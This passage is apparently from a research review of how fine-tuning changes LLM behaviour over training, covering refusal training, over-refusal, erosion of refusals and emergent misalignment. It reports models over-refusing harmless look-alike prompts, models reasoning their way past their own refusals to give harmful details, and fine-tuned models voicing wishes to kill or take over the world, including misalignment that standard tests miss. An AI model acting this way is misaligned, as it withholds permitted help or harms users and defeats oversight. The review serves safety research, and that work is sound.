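In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues added 100 to 2,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. Trained without any refusals, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 refusals, and 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially on test prompts from other sources. Adding refusals hardly changed the models' general ability.

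With 2,000 refusals in its training data, however, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of that kind. Refusals also carried over imperfectly from one format to another. Models trained on the refusal set's original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same questions reworded as instructions.

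This experiment varies the number of unique examples but not how many times each is repeated. Every model trained for four epochs, and increasing the refusals from 100 to 2,000 raised the number of updates only from about 630 to about 690, because most of the data was ordinary instructions. The refusals also became more varied, and their share of the data rose from 0.5% to 9%. The over-refusal at 2,000 examples is therefore weak evidence of what extra passes over 100 examples would do.

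The number of refusals a model needs in training depends on the kind of request. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) used the same recipe on Llama 7B as a baseline for their own method in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*. With 1,000 refusals, the model gave harmful answers to 10 of 178 prompts about hate speech. That rose to 22 with 500 refusals, 40 with 300, and 70 with 100. On three other sets of harmful prompts, it gave five or fewer harmful answers regardless of the number of refusals.

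Training on preference pairs can also make models safer on new topics. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, using about 2,000 examples from the Egida dataset. Each example paired one of the model's own unsafe answers with a safe answer from a different model. The test requests covered weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health, and both these topics and the disguises used in the requests were absent from the training data. The rate of unsafe answers fell by 10% to 30%. They also varied the amount of data. Like the 2023 experiment, this tests the effect of adding unique examples, which here also adds updates to each pass. It doesn't test the effect of repeating the same 2,000 pairs.

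### Why harmless requests get caught

Every update changes weights that the model uses for all prompts, so teaching it to refuse one request also changes its replies to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses this to explain over-refusal. The analysis covers only the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

The idea is easiest to follow if the model has only two options, to refuse or to answer. Let $s(x)$ be the log-odds that it refuses prompt $x$, and $p(x)$ the corresponding probability. One update on a harmful prompt $x$, with a refusal as the target, changes the log-odds for another prompt $x'$ by about

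$$\Delta s(x') \approx \eta \,(1 - p(x))\; k(x', x), \qquad k(x', x) = \nabla s(x') \cdot \nabla s(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla s$ lists how much the log-odds would change with a small change to each weight. The product $k$ is large when the same weights affect both prompts in the same direction. The full version replaces $k$ with a matrix covering every token in the vocabulary.

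As an invented example, suppose the model starts with log-odds of −4 on every prompt, which is a 2% chance of refusing. Suppose also that similarity to a typical harmful training prompt is 1 for other harmful prompts, 0.8 for harmless look-alikes and 0.1 for ordinary prompts. By the time training has added 5 to the log-odds for unseen harmful prompts, it has added 4 for the look-alikes and 0.5 for the ordinary prompts. The same mechanism has then raised the chance of refusing to 73% for unseen harmful prompts, which is useful, and to 50% for look-alikes, which is unwanted. The chance for ordinary prompts is 3%.

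To measure the similarity, the study used 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Harmful prompts and look-alikes were very similar from the start and stayed almost as similar during fine-tuning, so the model was learning to refuse without learning to tell the two groups apart.

The factor $1 - p(x)$ also weakens updates as the model learns to refuse. When the model refuses a training prompt with probability 0.99, another update on that prompt is only a fiftieth as strong as it was at 0.5. If this account is right, most of the spillover should happen before the model has fitted its refusals, and further passes should add little. The account does not predict a sudden late rise in over-refusal.

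The study then tested a separate stage before the usual fine-tuning, meant to reduce the similarity directly by pushing apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. For comparison, another version only added look-alikes with helpful answers to the fine-tuning data. XSTest and OR-Bench are two sets of these look-alikes.

| Model | Training | XSTest prompts answered | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
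|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | refusals | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | refusals and look-alikes | 75% | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | separation, then refusals | 98% | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | refusals | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | refusals and look-alikes | 74% | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | separation, then refusals | 93% | 71% | 94% |

The separation stage helped much more than the added examples, which supports the idea that similarity matters. OR-Bench gives the fairer comparison because the look-alikes used in training came from XSTest.

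That overlap makes one XSTest result surprising. After three epochs of training on XSTest prompts with helpful answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused a quarter of the XSTest prompts, so it was far from fitting those examples. More epochs might have corrected many of these refusals, but the run ended there.

### Early or late?

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that over-refusal develops early in fine-tuning, whereas Lu and colleagues found hardly any at first and more as training continued. Both papers list Yuxiao Lu as first author. The experiments are similar in size but differ in their models, safety data and, most importantly, what they measured.

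| | 2026 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 7B and 13B |
| Ordinary instructions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety data | 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals | 1,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers to avoid |
| Length | 3 epochs, about 490 updates | 3 epochs, about 660 updates |
| Measure behind the claim about timing | probability of typical refusal phrases | share of look-alikes refused |

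The 2026 measure adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Early and midway through training, this total reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. That figure comes from one prompt, but averages over several hundred prompts also rose sharply for harmful, look-alike and ordinary requests.

A refusal phrase with a 10% probability may never appear in the output, because the model in this study always wrote the most probable next token. The tendency to refuse can therefore grow for a while before the model refuses more often, much as the arithmetic network built its rule before its answers improved. When the 2026 study counted actual refusals on XSTest, the pattern matched the 2024 one. The model refused few prompts of either kind at first, and more of both as training went on.

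The two results are compatible on timing, since the tendency appears early and the refusals become visible later. Neither shows a late generalization shift, because neither study compares the change with how closely the model had fitted its training examples. One epoch took about 160 updates in the 2026 experiment and 220 in the 2024 one, and any rise during that first pass happened before any example was repeated. The growth after that pass could come from repeated examples or just from more updates.

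The 2024 experiment adds some evidence about the cause because its training data contained no refusals. Lu and colleagues penalized the model for giving probability to harmful answers, without specifying what it should say instead. After 500 updates, a moderation tool classified all of Llama 7B's replies to harmful prompts as safe, but the model had also begun to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When Lu and colleagues plotted over-refusal against safety at different stages of training, every method fell along the same curve, including the baseline trained on refusals.

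They conclude that refusals in the data don't cause over-refusal, but the experiment shows only that over-refusal can arise without them. The similarity account can also explain this result, because an update that makes answers to harmful prompts less likely will also affect answers to similar harmless prompts. If the shared curve holds more widely, extra training of this kind moves a model further along the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, and a developer needs different data or a different method to change the trade-off itself.

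### Refusal triggers and matched examples

Part of the problem is that a harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless text. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts that a model learns to associate with refusing. For instance, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, and nothing in the training example shows which part made the request harmful.

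To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt while keeping everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and retrieve them. They also produced three rewordings, each less like the original than the last.

The starting model was a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed, and it refused 4% of these harmless requests. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them and 96% of the most distant rewordings. When harmless training data carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the most distant. The decline with distance suggests that the model had picked up cues from its specific training prompts. In a related model, the harmless test requests it refused had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the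 requests it answered did.

Xue and colleagues then trained on the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general instructions. The table gives the results for the same Llama 3 model.

| Harmless training data | Everyday requests refused | Maths problems refused | OR-Bench look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
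| model before fine-tuning | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| about 22,000 general instructions | 57% | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 248 matched examples | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched examples prevented far more over-refusal with about 1% as much harmless data, though safety was somewhat worse. On all five harmless test sets, both models' refusal rates ended at or above where they started, although the paper describes them as falling below their original level.

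The two runs differ in the kind and number of harmless examples, and may also differ in how often each example repeats. If both runs had the same number of updates on harmless data, the model trained on each matched example about 90 times as often as on each general instruction. Repetition could then explain part of the benefit, although repeating general instructions seems unlikely to have taught the model the same distinction.

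Other attempts to add look-alikes have been less successful. Lu and colleagues generated 3,335 harmless prompts containing alarming words from their harmful ones and added them to the training data with helpful answers. Llama 7B was less safe when trained with these prompts than without them, and strengthening the penalty on harmful answers made it reply in languages other than English. These prompts matched the harmful ones much more loosely than look-alikes that keep all of a harmful prompt's harmless content, which may be why the results differ.

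Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason why a model can still refuse harmless look-alikes after training on correct answers to them. They compared the gradients, or proposed weight changes, from different kinds of training examples in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from harmful examples pointed in similar directions, partly because refusals are worded similarly. Helpful answers vary more, and their gradients were more scattered.

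Two hundred gradients of size 1 that point in exactly the same direction add up to a total of size 200, but 200 in unrelated directions add up to only about 14, the square root of 200. In real training, gradients fall somewhere between these extremes.

The combined push from the harmful examples can then move a look-alike towards refusal. For a look-alike prompt, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct helpful answer. A small update along the average gradient $\bar g$ of the harmful examples changes it by

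$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}}) \cdot \bar g$$

where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or answer that prompt. Refusal becomes relatively more likely if the harmful examples have more in common with the first gradient than with the second, and Chen and colleagues found that they did.

Another epoch doesn't remove this imbalance, since it repeats the updates from both sets of examples. But gradients shrink as the model fits its examples. If the model fits the short, repetitive refusals first, more of the remaining gradient will come from the look-alikes, and over-refusal could fall again in later epochs. This is only a prediction from the gradients, and testing it would require checkpoints from a long run on a fixed dataset.

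Their own training runs lasted five epochs on 200 refusals, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 look-alikes, or 625 updates with batches of four. Ordinary SFT on this mixture made Llama-2-7B-Chat much less prone to over-refusal. It answered 66% of hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 26%, and 92% of prompts in OKTest, which contributed nothing to the training data, up from 76%. Safety fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.9% on one set of tests. Removing the refusal direction from the look-alikes' gradients and separating the representations raised the OR-Bench figure further, to 77%.

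Several passes over a small safety dataset can therefore reduce over-refusal as well as increase it. Llama-2-7B-Chat had already had extensive safety training and refused too much before this training, while Bianchi's and Lu's groups started with models that rarely refused. The mixture also mattered, because a fifth of the examples were look-alikes. The same training led another chat model, Gemma-7B-it, to answer more of the OKTest prompts but slightly fewer of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

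### How training on harmless data wears refusals down

Developers often fine-tune a model again for another purpose, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. This happened in the maths training by Ren and colleagues, in which coding and science scores dipped and then recovered. They tested the models on harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored 5.

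In all three models tested, attack success rose across checkpoints during training on long reasoning traces. The same test was also run on models trained on the solutions without reasoning traces. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B before training and after eight epochs.

| Training data | Attack success | Answers with self-rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| maths without reasoning traces | 23.3% | 31.0% |
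| maths with reasoning traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

In self-rationalization, the model recognizes that a request is a problem, then writes a justification for helping, such as an educational purpose. Before training, the model often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, it tended to begin with a warning, reason that the request could have an acceptable purpose, and then provide the harmful details with caveats.

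Both runs had the same number of examples, epochs and updates, so neither repetition nor extra updates alone can explain why one model became so much less safe. The reasoning traces caused this difference. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces teach the model a general habit of looking for ways around obstacles, and that it comes to treat its own refusal as an obstacle.

The evidence for self-rationalization as the cause is weaker. Across the checkpoints of the run with traces, self-rationalization had a correlation of 0.98 with attack success. In the run without traces, there was no such relationship, and self-rationalization became five times as common while attack success hardly changed. A model can apparently write the justification without giving the worst answers. The detector also works by matching phrases, so longer answers give it more text to match.

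Much of the damage probably came early. Attack success averaged 44.8% over the checkpoints of the run with traces, about three quarters of the way from its starting value to its final one. If these were the same eight checkpoints that Ren and colleagues used for the ability tests, five came from the first two epochs, and an average that high would be difficult to reach if safety had held until late in the run. It is unclear how much of the later rise came from repetition, because Ren and colleagues report only abilities, not safety, when they compare repeated and unique maths problems.

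Qwen3-14B was also a base model, so the refusals that faded came from its pretraining data. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports results for a safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before and after fine-tuning on school-level maths problems. The model refused 95.5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 81.0% afterwards. Its refusals of harmless prompts fell by almost as many percentage points, from 19.8% to 7.3%, whereas both kinds of refusal had risen together in the safety fine-tunes.

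How much refusal behaviour a model loses depends on the combination of model and data. With the same recipe, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after the maths training, but only 49.6% after training on general instructions. A developer who tested one harmless dataset could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

How often a model still refuses after training also depends on which tokens the training emphasizes. In the maths data, the final answers make up only 5% of the tokens, and the working makes up the rest. When Heimann and Jacob gave the two parts equal weight in the loss, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still refused 85.7% of harmful prompts after training, compared with 81.0% without the reweighting. The refusal rate was higher in all five random seeds. The model trained on the same problems in both cases and learned the task about as well, with a maths accuracy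 of 67.4% instead of 68.4%.

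## Does broad misalignment appear only after the narrow task is learned?

Some very large models fine-tuned on insecure code learned to write such code before they began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. When the training data was bad advice, the harmful answers began much sooner. Both patterns appeared within a single pass over the data, so repetition can't explain them. A few other experiments repeat examples, and in the most direct one, the result depended heavily on which examples the model saw again.

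### From insecure code to harmful answers

Harmless maths training weakened refusals in the models that Ren's group tested. Emergent misalignment is a broader side effect, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow flawed task gives harmful answers to ordinary, unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The fine-tuned model produced text expressing a willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect.

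Researchers have since reported the effect with many other kinds of data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 fine-tuning files from this and closely related research, 41 of which reportedly cause emergent misalignment. The files cover 19 domains, including bad medical, legal and financial advice, sports and aesthetic preferences.

These datasets teach the opposite of what a safety dataset teaches, but are otherwise similar. They contain a few thousand short examples of one kind of behaviour, and the interesting effects occur on inputs that no example covers. Studies using them have also tested a series of checkpoints for both the trained skill and behaviour outside the training task, which refusal studies mostly have not done.

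Refusal tests barely detect the change caused by training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and compared the model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. The insecure model scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But it refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure model.

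### Thirteen models and one pass over the data

Betley and colleagues had drawn an analogy between emergent misalignment and grokking. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a similar delay in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each run was a single epoch of 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or 43 updates. They repeated most runs with a second random seed.

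They tested the models by having them finish 240 neutral sentences, three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. A separate model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is

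$$\text{gap} = \text{average score after secure code} - \text{average score after insecure code}$$

Subtracting one score from the other controls for the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had a statistically significant gap with both seeds. Three more had a significant gap with only one seed.

| Model | Gap, seed 1 | Gap, seed 2 | Last safe update | Task learned by then |
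|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 | 28 (seed 2) | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34, not significant | 2.29 | 36 (seed 2) | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 | 32 (seed 2) | 100% |

Schreiber and Goldstein defined the last safe checkpoint in each run as the latest one without a significant gap. They measured task learning on held-out coding problems, as a share of the total change in how secure the model's code was. By the last safe checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs with misalignment.

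DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the pattern most clearly. With the first seed, the gap stayed near zero until update 8, by which point the model had learned 93% of the task, and then widened sharply. This is about the closest a fine-tuned language model has come to the delay in grokking, although here the delayed change was for the worse.

The change came after the model had learned the task, but not late in the run. By update 8 the model had processed 8 × 128 = 1,024 examples, less than a fifth of the dataset, and none of them twice. Any later change came from more updates on new examples. A model that has learned to write insecure code in general also hasn't necessarily fitted the particular programs in its training data, so these results meet the definition of a late generalization shift only if the threshold is skill at the task.

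The timing also depended on which behaviour was measured. Truthfulness declined in 13 runs. In 11 of them, the decline came after the model had learned an average of 99% of the task, a pattern that Schreiber and Goldstein call "Solve-Then-Generalize". In the other two, it came at the start or before the model had made any measurable progress on the task, which they call "Generalize-First". In one of those two, the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness was already worse after update 3, when the model had learned 6% of the task, but the sentence completions showed no significant misalignment until after update 36.

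OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints during a run, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't look for a safe checkpoint in GPT-4o. Instead, they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. Only the learning rate changed, so the smaller gap came from smaller updates, not less repetition or data. As in the long maths runs by Ren's group, the size of the updates can matter as much as their number.

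### How safe is a safe checkpoint?

A checkpoint counted as safe if its gap had a p-value of at least 0.05. A p-value that high can mean that there is no difference or that the test was too imprecise to detect one. Imprecision was a real problem in the published results. With its first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 1.34 points (p = 0.205) and counted as having no emergent misalignment, while Qwen3-235B had smaller gaps with both seeds and counted as consistently misaligned.

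A gap of 1.34 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 1.06 points, so the test could detect only gaps larger than about 2.1. The second seed of the same model ended with a gap of 2.29 and a p-value of 0.010, which implies that the test could detect only gaps larger than about 1.7 for that seed. If the test was no more precise at update 36, when the model last counted as safe, three quarters of the final gap could already have existed without being detected.

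An imprecise test can make a gradual change look delayed. Suppose the gap grows by 0.05 points with every update, starting with the first, and the test can detect only gaps of at least 1 point. The test will find no misalignment until update 20, halfway through the run, when the model may have already learned most of the task. This explanation is less convincing for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the gap stayed close to zero and then grew quickly to 3 or 4 points. It is more of a concern for the three models whose results changed with the seed.

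The comparison model also sets a low standard. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code gave misaligned completions 22% of the time, so a checkpoint with no gap could still be considerably misaligned. The definition is reasonable for isolating the effect of insecure code, but a developer would want to know how the checkpoint compares with the model before any fine-tuning.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether the safe checkpoints already had hidden misalignment. They added hostile instructions, such as telling the model to be evil, and measured the share of misaligned completions.

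| Model and instruction | After secure code | Stopped early on insecure code | Full run on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, "malicious", "evil" or "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the early checkpoint was much closer to the secure model than to the fully trained one, which supports the idea of a late change. For Qwen3-235B, most of the difference between the secure and fully trained models was already present at the checkpoint that had passed the ordinary test, so the tendency toward misalignment had formed before the misalignment became visible.

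Ordinary tests can miss misalignment in other ways too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a system prompt about coding, which made the questions look more like the insecure-code data, it still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A curve drawn only from the questions without that prompt would make the model look fully recovered.

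One or two runs also give little evidence of when misalignment usually begins. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe update was update 24 with one seed and update 12 with the other. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tune to checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining. It made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect reversed repeatedly during pretraining.

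### Bad advice spreads sooner

The delay largely disappeared when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the sentence completions, including the small ones that training on insecure code had not affected. The last safe checkpoint was never later than update 4, and one model had no safe checkpoint. On average, only 39% of the eventual improvement in training loss had occurred by the last safe checkpoint, and no model reached 90% of that improvement without becoming misaligned.

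They contrast this 39% with the 93% for insecure code, but the code figure is based on skill at the task and the medical one on training loss, which usually keeps falling after a skill has levelled off. The update numbers are a better comparison, and they are also lower for medical advice (updates 1 to 4) than for code (8 to 36).

Truthfulness held up longer than general alignment in several of the medical runs. It declined in seven of the 12 models. Six of those seven had a safe checkpoint, and by that checkpoint they had made an average of 88% of their improvement in loss. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct became significantly misaligned on the sentence completions after update 4 but showed no significant loss of truthfulness until after update 40.

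Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) also found early changes from medical data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and maths data with different amounts of bad content and tested it every two updates. They scored it separately for hallucination (made-up facts) and "evil" (actively trying to harm or manipulate). In the medical runs, hallucination rose sharply from update 2, and evil answers began to appear at updates 14 to 16, 3–4% of the way through training. By then, the model hadn't seen any example twice unless the runs had 25 epochs or more.

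Park and colleagues report that hallucination appeared 18 to 22 checkpoints before evil answers. With a checkpoint every two updates, that delay would be 36 to 44 updates, which is inconsistent with evil answers appearing by update 16. Hallucination does seem to come first, but the reported length of the delay doesn't seem reliable. In the maths runs, hallucination rose while evil scores stayed below 0.75%, so a rise in hallucination doesn't always lead to malicious answers.

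The study doesn't measure how well the model had learned to give bad advice, so it can't show whether the malicious answers came after it learned the task. The model started making up medical facts before it expressed a wish to harm people. This order makes sense, because making up medical facts is closer to what the training data teaches.

Distance from the training data may explain much of the difference between advice and code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave the most harmful answers to the closest prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

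The data's format also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. In the natural-language experiments in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task, such as giving advice or summarizing, than to prompts on the same topic. Misalignment from bad medical advice may therefore spread sooner than misalignment from insecure code partly because most test questions also ask for advice or an opinion, not only because medicine is closer to questions of harm.

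If this is right, a behaviour far from the training data may change late simply because training affects it weakly, so the change takes longer to become detectable. It also suggests that a refusal set should affect most of its intended targets early, since ordinary-language requests resemble the training prompts. The refusal experiments fit that prediction, because the tendency to refuse harmless requests rose within the first few hundred updates. A late change would be more likely on requests in unusual formats.

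### Skill levels off, but loss keeps falling

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way for models to learn the narrow task thoroughly without becoming broadly misaligned. They first compared training loss with harmfulness across several Qwen and Phi-4 models and datasets. In most cases, models with lower loss were more misaligned, and the relationship was roughly logarithmic.

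They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 updates per run, using different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly, which might push the model towards a different solution. For each set of test questions, they looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

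| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest difference in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 17.0 |
| General user questions | 24 | 18.8 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Harmfulness questions | 24 | 15.7 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 2.1 |

When tested on 24 questions, some runs seemed to have learned the task while staying much better aligned, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared with several hundred questions. Anyone who uses a small test to choose between checkpoints could have the same problem, because a checkpoint that looks unusually safe may have scored well by chance.

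This may be compatible with the finding that early stopping can separate the task from misalignment, though the two seem to contradict each other. Schreiber and Goldstein measured skill at insecure coding, and a model can reach a perfect score on that measure while its training loss is still falling. If misalignment grows as training loss falls, it will keep growing after the skill levels off, so it will appear late in a plot against skill. It might increase gradually, with no delay, in a plot against loss.

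The GPT-4o run with the very low learning rate may be an example. It kept nearly all the skill, but the smaller updates probably made it fit the training text less closely. Checking this would require GPT-4o's training loss, which Schreiber and Goldstein could not see.

The choice of data could also account for the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule only for financial advice, and early stopping failed for medical advice, which is similar in form. Nobody has run the same search for alternative solutions with insecure code on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1. Zhang and colleagues also note in their slides that their schedules may all have led to much the same solution. That would fit the finding in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that the general solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

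### Is there a sudden turn inside the model?

A late shift would be easier to identify if something measurable changed in the weights at the same time. Turner and colleagues reported such a change in 2025. They fine-tuned models with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The direction in which the adapter was moving changed abruptly at this transition.

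Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. If $v_t$ is a vector of adapter weights at update $t$, the measure of turning is

$$c_t = \cos\left(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\right)$$

The two differences are vectors from the current weights to the weights five updates later and five updates earlier. If the weights are moving in a straight line, these vectors point in opposite directions and $c_t$ is −1. If the weights reverse direction, $c_t$ is close to +1.

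The measure $c_t$ spiked around update 200, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later in training, it rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues conclude that the transition is not a dependable sign of misalignment.

But their evidence against it has a weakness. The spike comes from a run with the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment rates they compare it with come from a run with a rank-32 adapter and half the learning rate, so the two could still match within a single run. They also tested behaviour with only eight questions, asked 50 times each, so their behaviour curves are noisy.

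Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the total change in behaviour into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, they found that style and persona changes peaked first and that alignment worsened last. This order supports the idea of a late shift, but alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change, and a change that small would also be the hardest to detect early.

So the evidence for a sudden internal change is mixed, and a developer can't yet rely on the weights to tell when behaviour is about to change. The modular addition networks are still the only case here where researchers could trace the mechanism behind a delayed change from start to finish.

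### What happens when the examples repeat

None of the timing results above depends on repeated examples. The most direct test of repetition is in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a study of which training examples contribute most to misalignment. In their main experiments, they trained OLMo 3 7B for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, in batches of 16. After training, about 45% of the model's answers to 44 unrelated questions were misaligned.

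They gave each training example an influence score, which is high when the weight changes the example would cause resemble those that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then trained new models on small parts of the data, sometimes repeating the examples to match the full run's total number of updates. One percent of the data is 59 examples, so matching the full run takes about 100 epochs.

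| Training data | Unique examples | Epochs | Updates | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all examples | 5,900 | 1 | 369 | about 45% |
| random 5% | 295 | 1 | 19 | slightly more than with all examples |
| 1% | 59 | 1 | 4 | few |
| most influential 1% | 59 | about 100 | about 369 | most of the full rate |
| least influential 1% | 59 | about 100 | about 369 | barely more than before training |

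A single pass over 59 examples unsurprisingly had little effect, since it took only four updates and the learning rate was still rising from zero during the first ten. About 100 passes over the 59 most influential examples brought back most of the misalignment, so a model doesn't need thousands of different examples to become broadly misaligned. But at the same number of updates, repetition gave no advantage over fresh data, unlike in the reasoning experiments, where repeating a small set worked much better than a single pass over a large one.

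The least influential examples, shown in the last row, were also bad advice, and a safety classifier rated them as unsafe, but training on them for about 100 passes hardly changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. Neither repetition nor the number of updates was therefore enough to cause misalignment, and the outcome depended on the content of the repeated examples.

These were extreme selections, and Paulo and colleagues don't describe a repeated run on a random 1%, which would be closer to using an ordinary small dataset. They chose examples using answers to the same questions they later used for testing, although the filtering results were similar when they used only half of the questions to choose. They also report final models rather than checkpoints, so it is unclear when during training the 100-epoch models became misaligned.

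The 5% result suggests an early change. A single pass over 295 random examples, or 19 updates, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole dataset. The misalignment rate reached as much as 60% with the most influential 5% of examples, and only 20% with another selection of the same size. Further training on new examples evidently doesn't always add to misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that misalignment grows as the model learns the task more thoroughly. But the learning rate in the 19-update run fell to zero by the end, so the resulting model isn't equivalent to an early checkpoint from the full run.

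A second pass can also follow different training, as in the study by Rao and colleagues, who trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice for the same questions, then on the bad advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply within five updates (40 examples) of good advice, and the second round of bad advice didn't bring it back. These results initially suggested that the good advice had a strong and lasting effect.

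Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice could make the model misaligned again, so its apparent resistance had come mostly from a superficial difference between the datasets. They take this as a sign that emergent misalignment itself may be shallow and easily affected by such details. In a long safety fine-tune, a change in behaviour between early and late checkpoints may have more to do with the style of the examples than with the values they are meant to teach.

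The best example of a change that continues over several epochs comes from an attempt to prevent misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found 20 features inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that increased or reduced misaligned answers when they adjusted them directly. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, with a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction:

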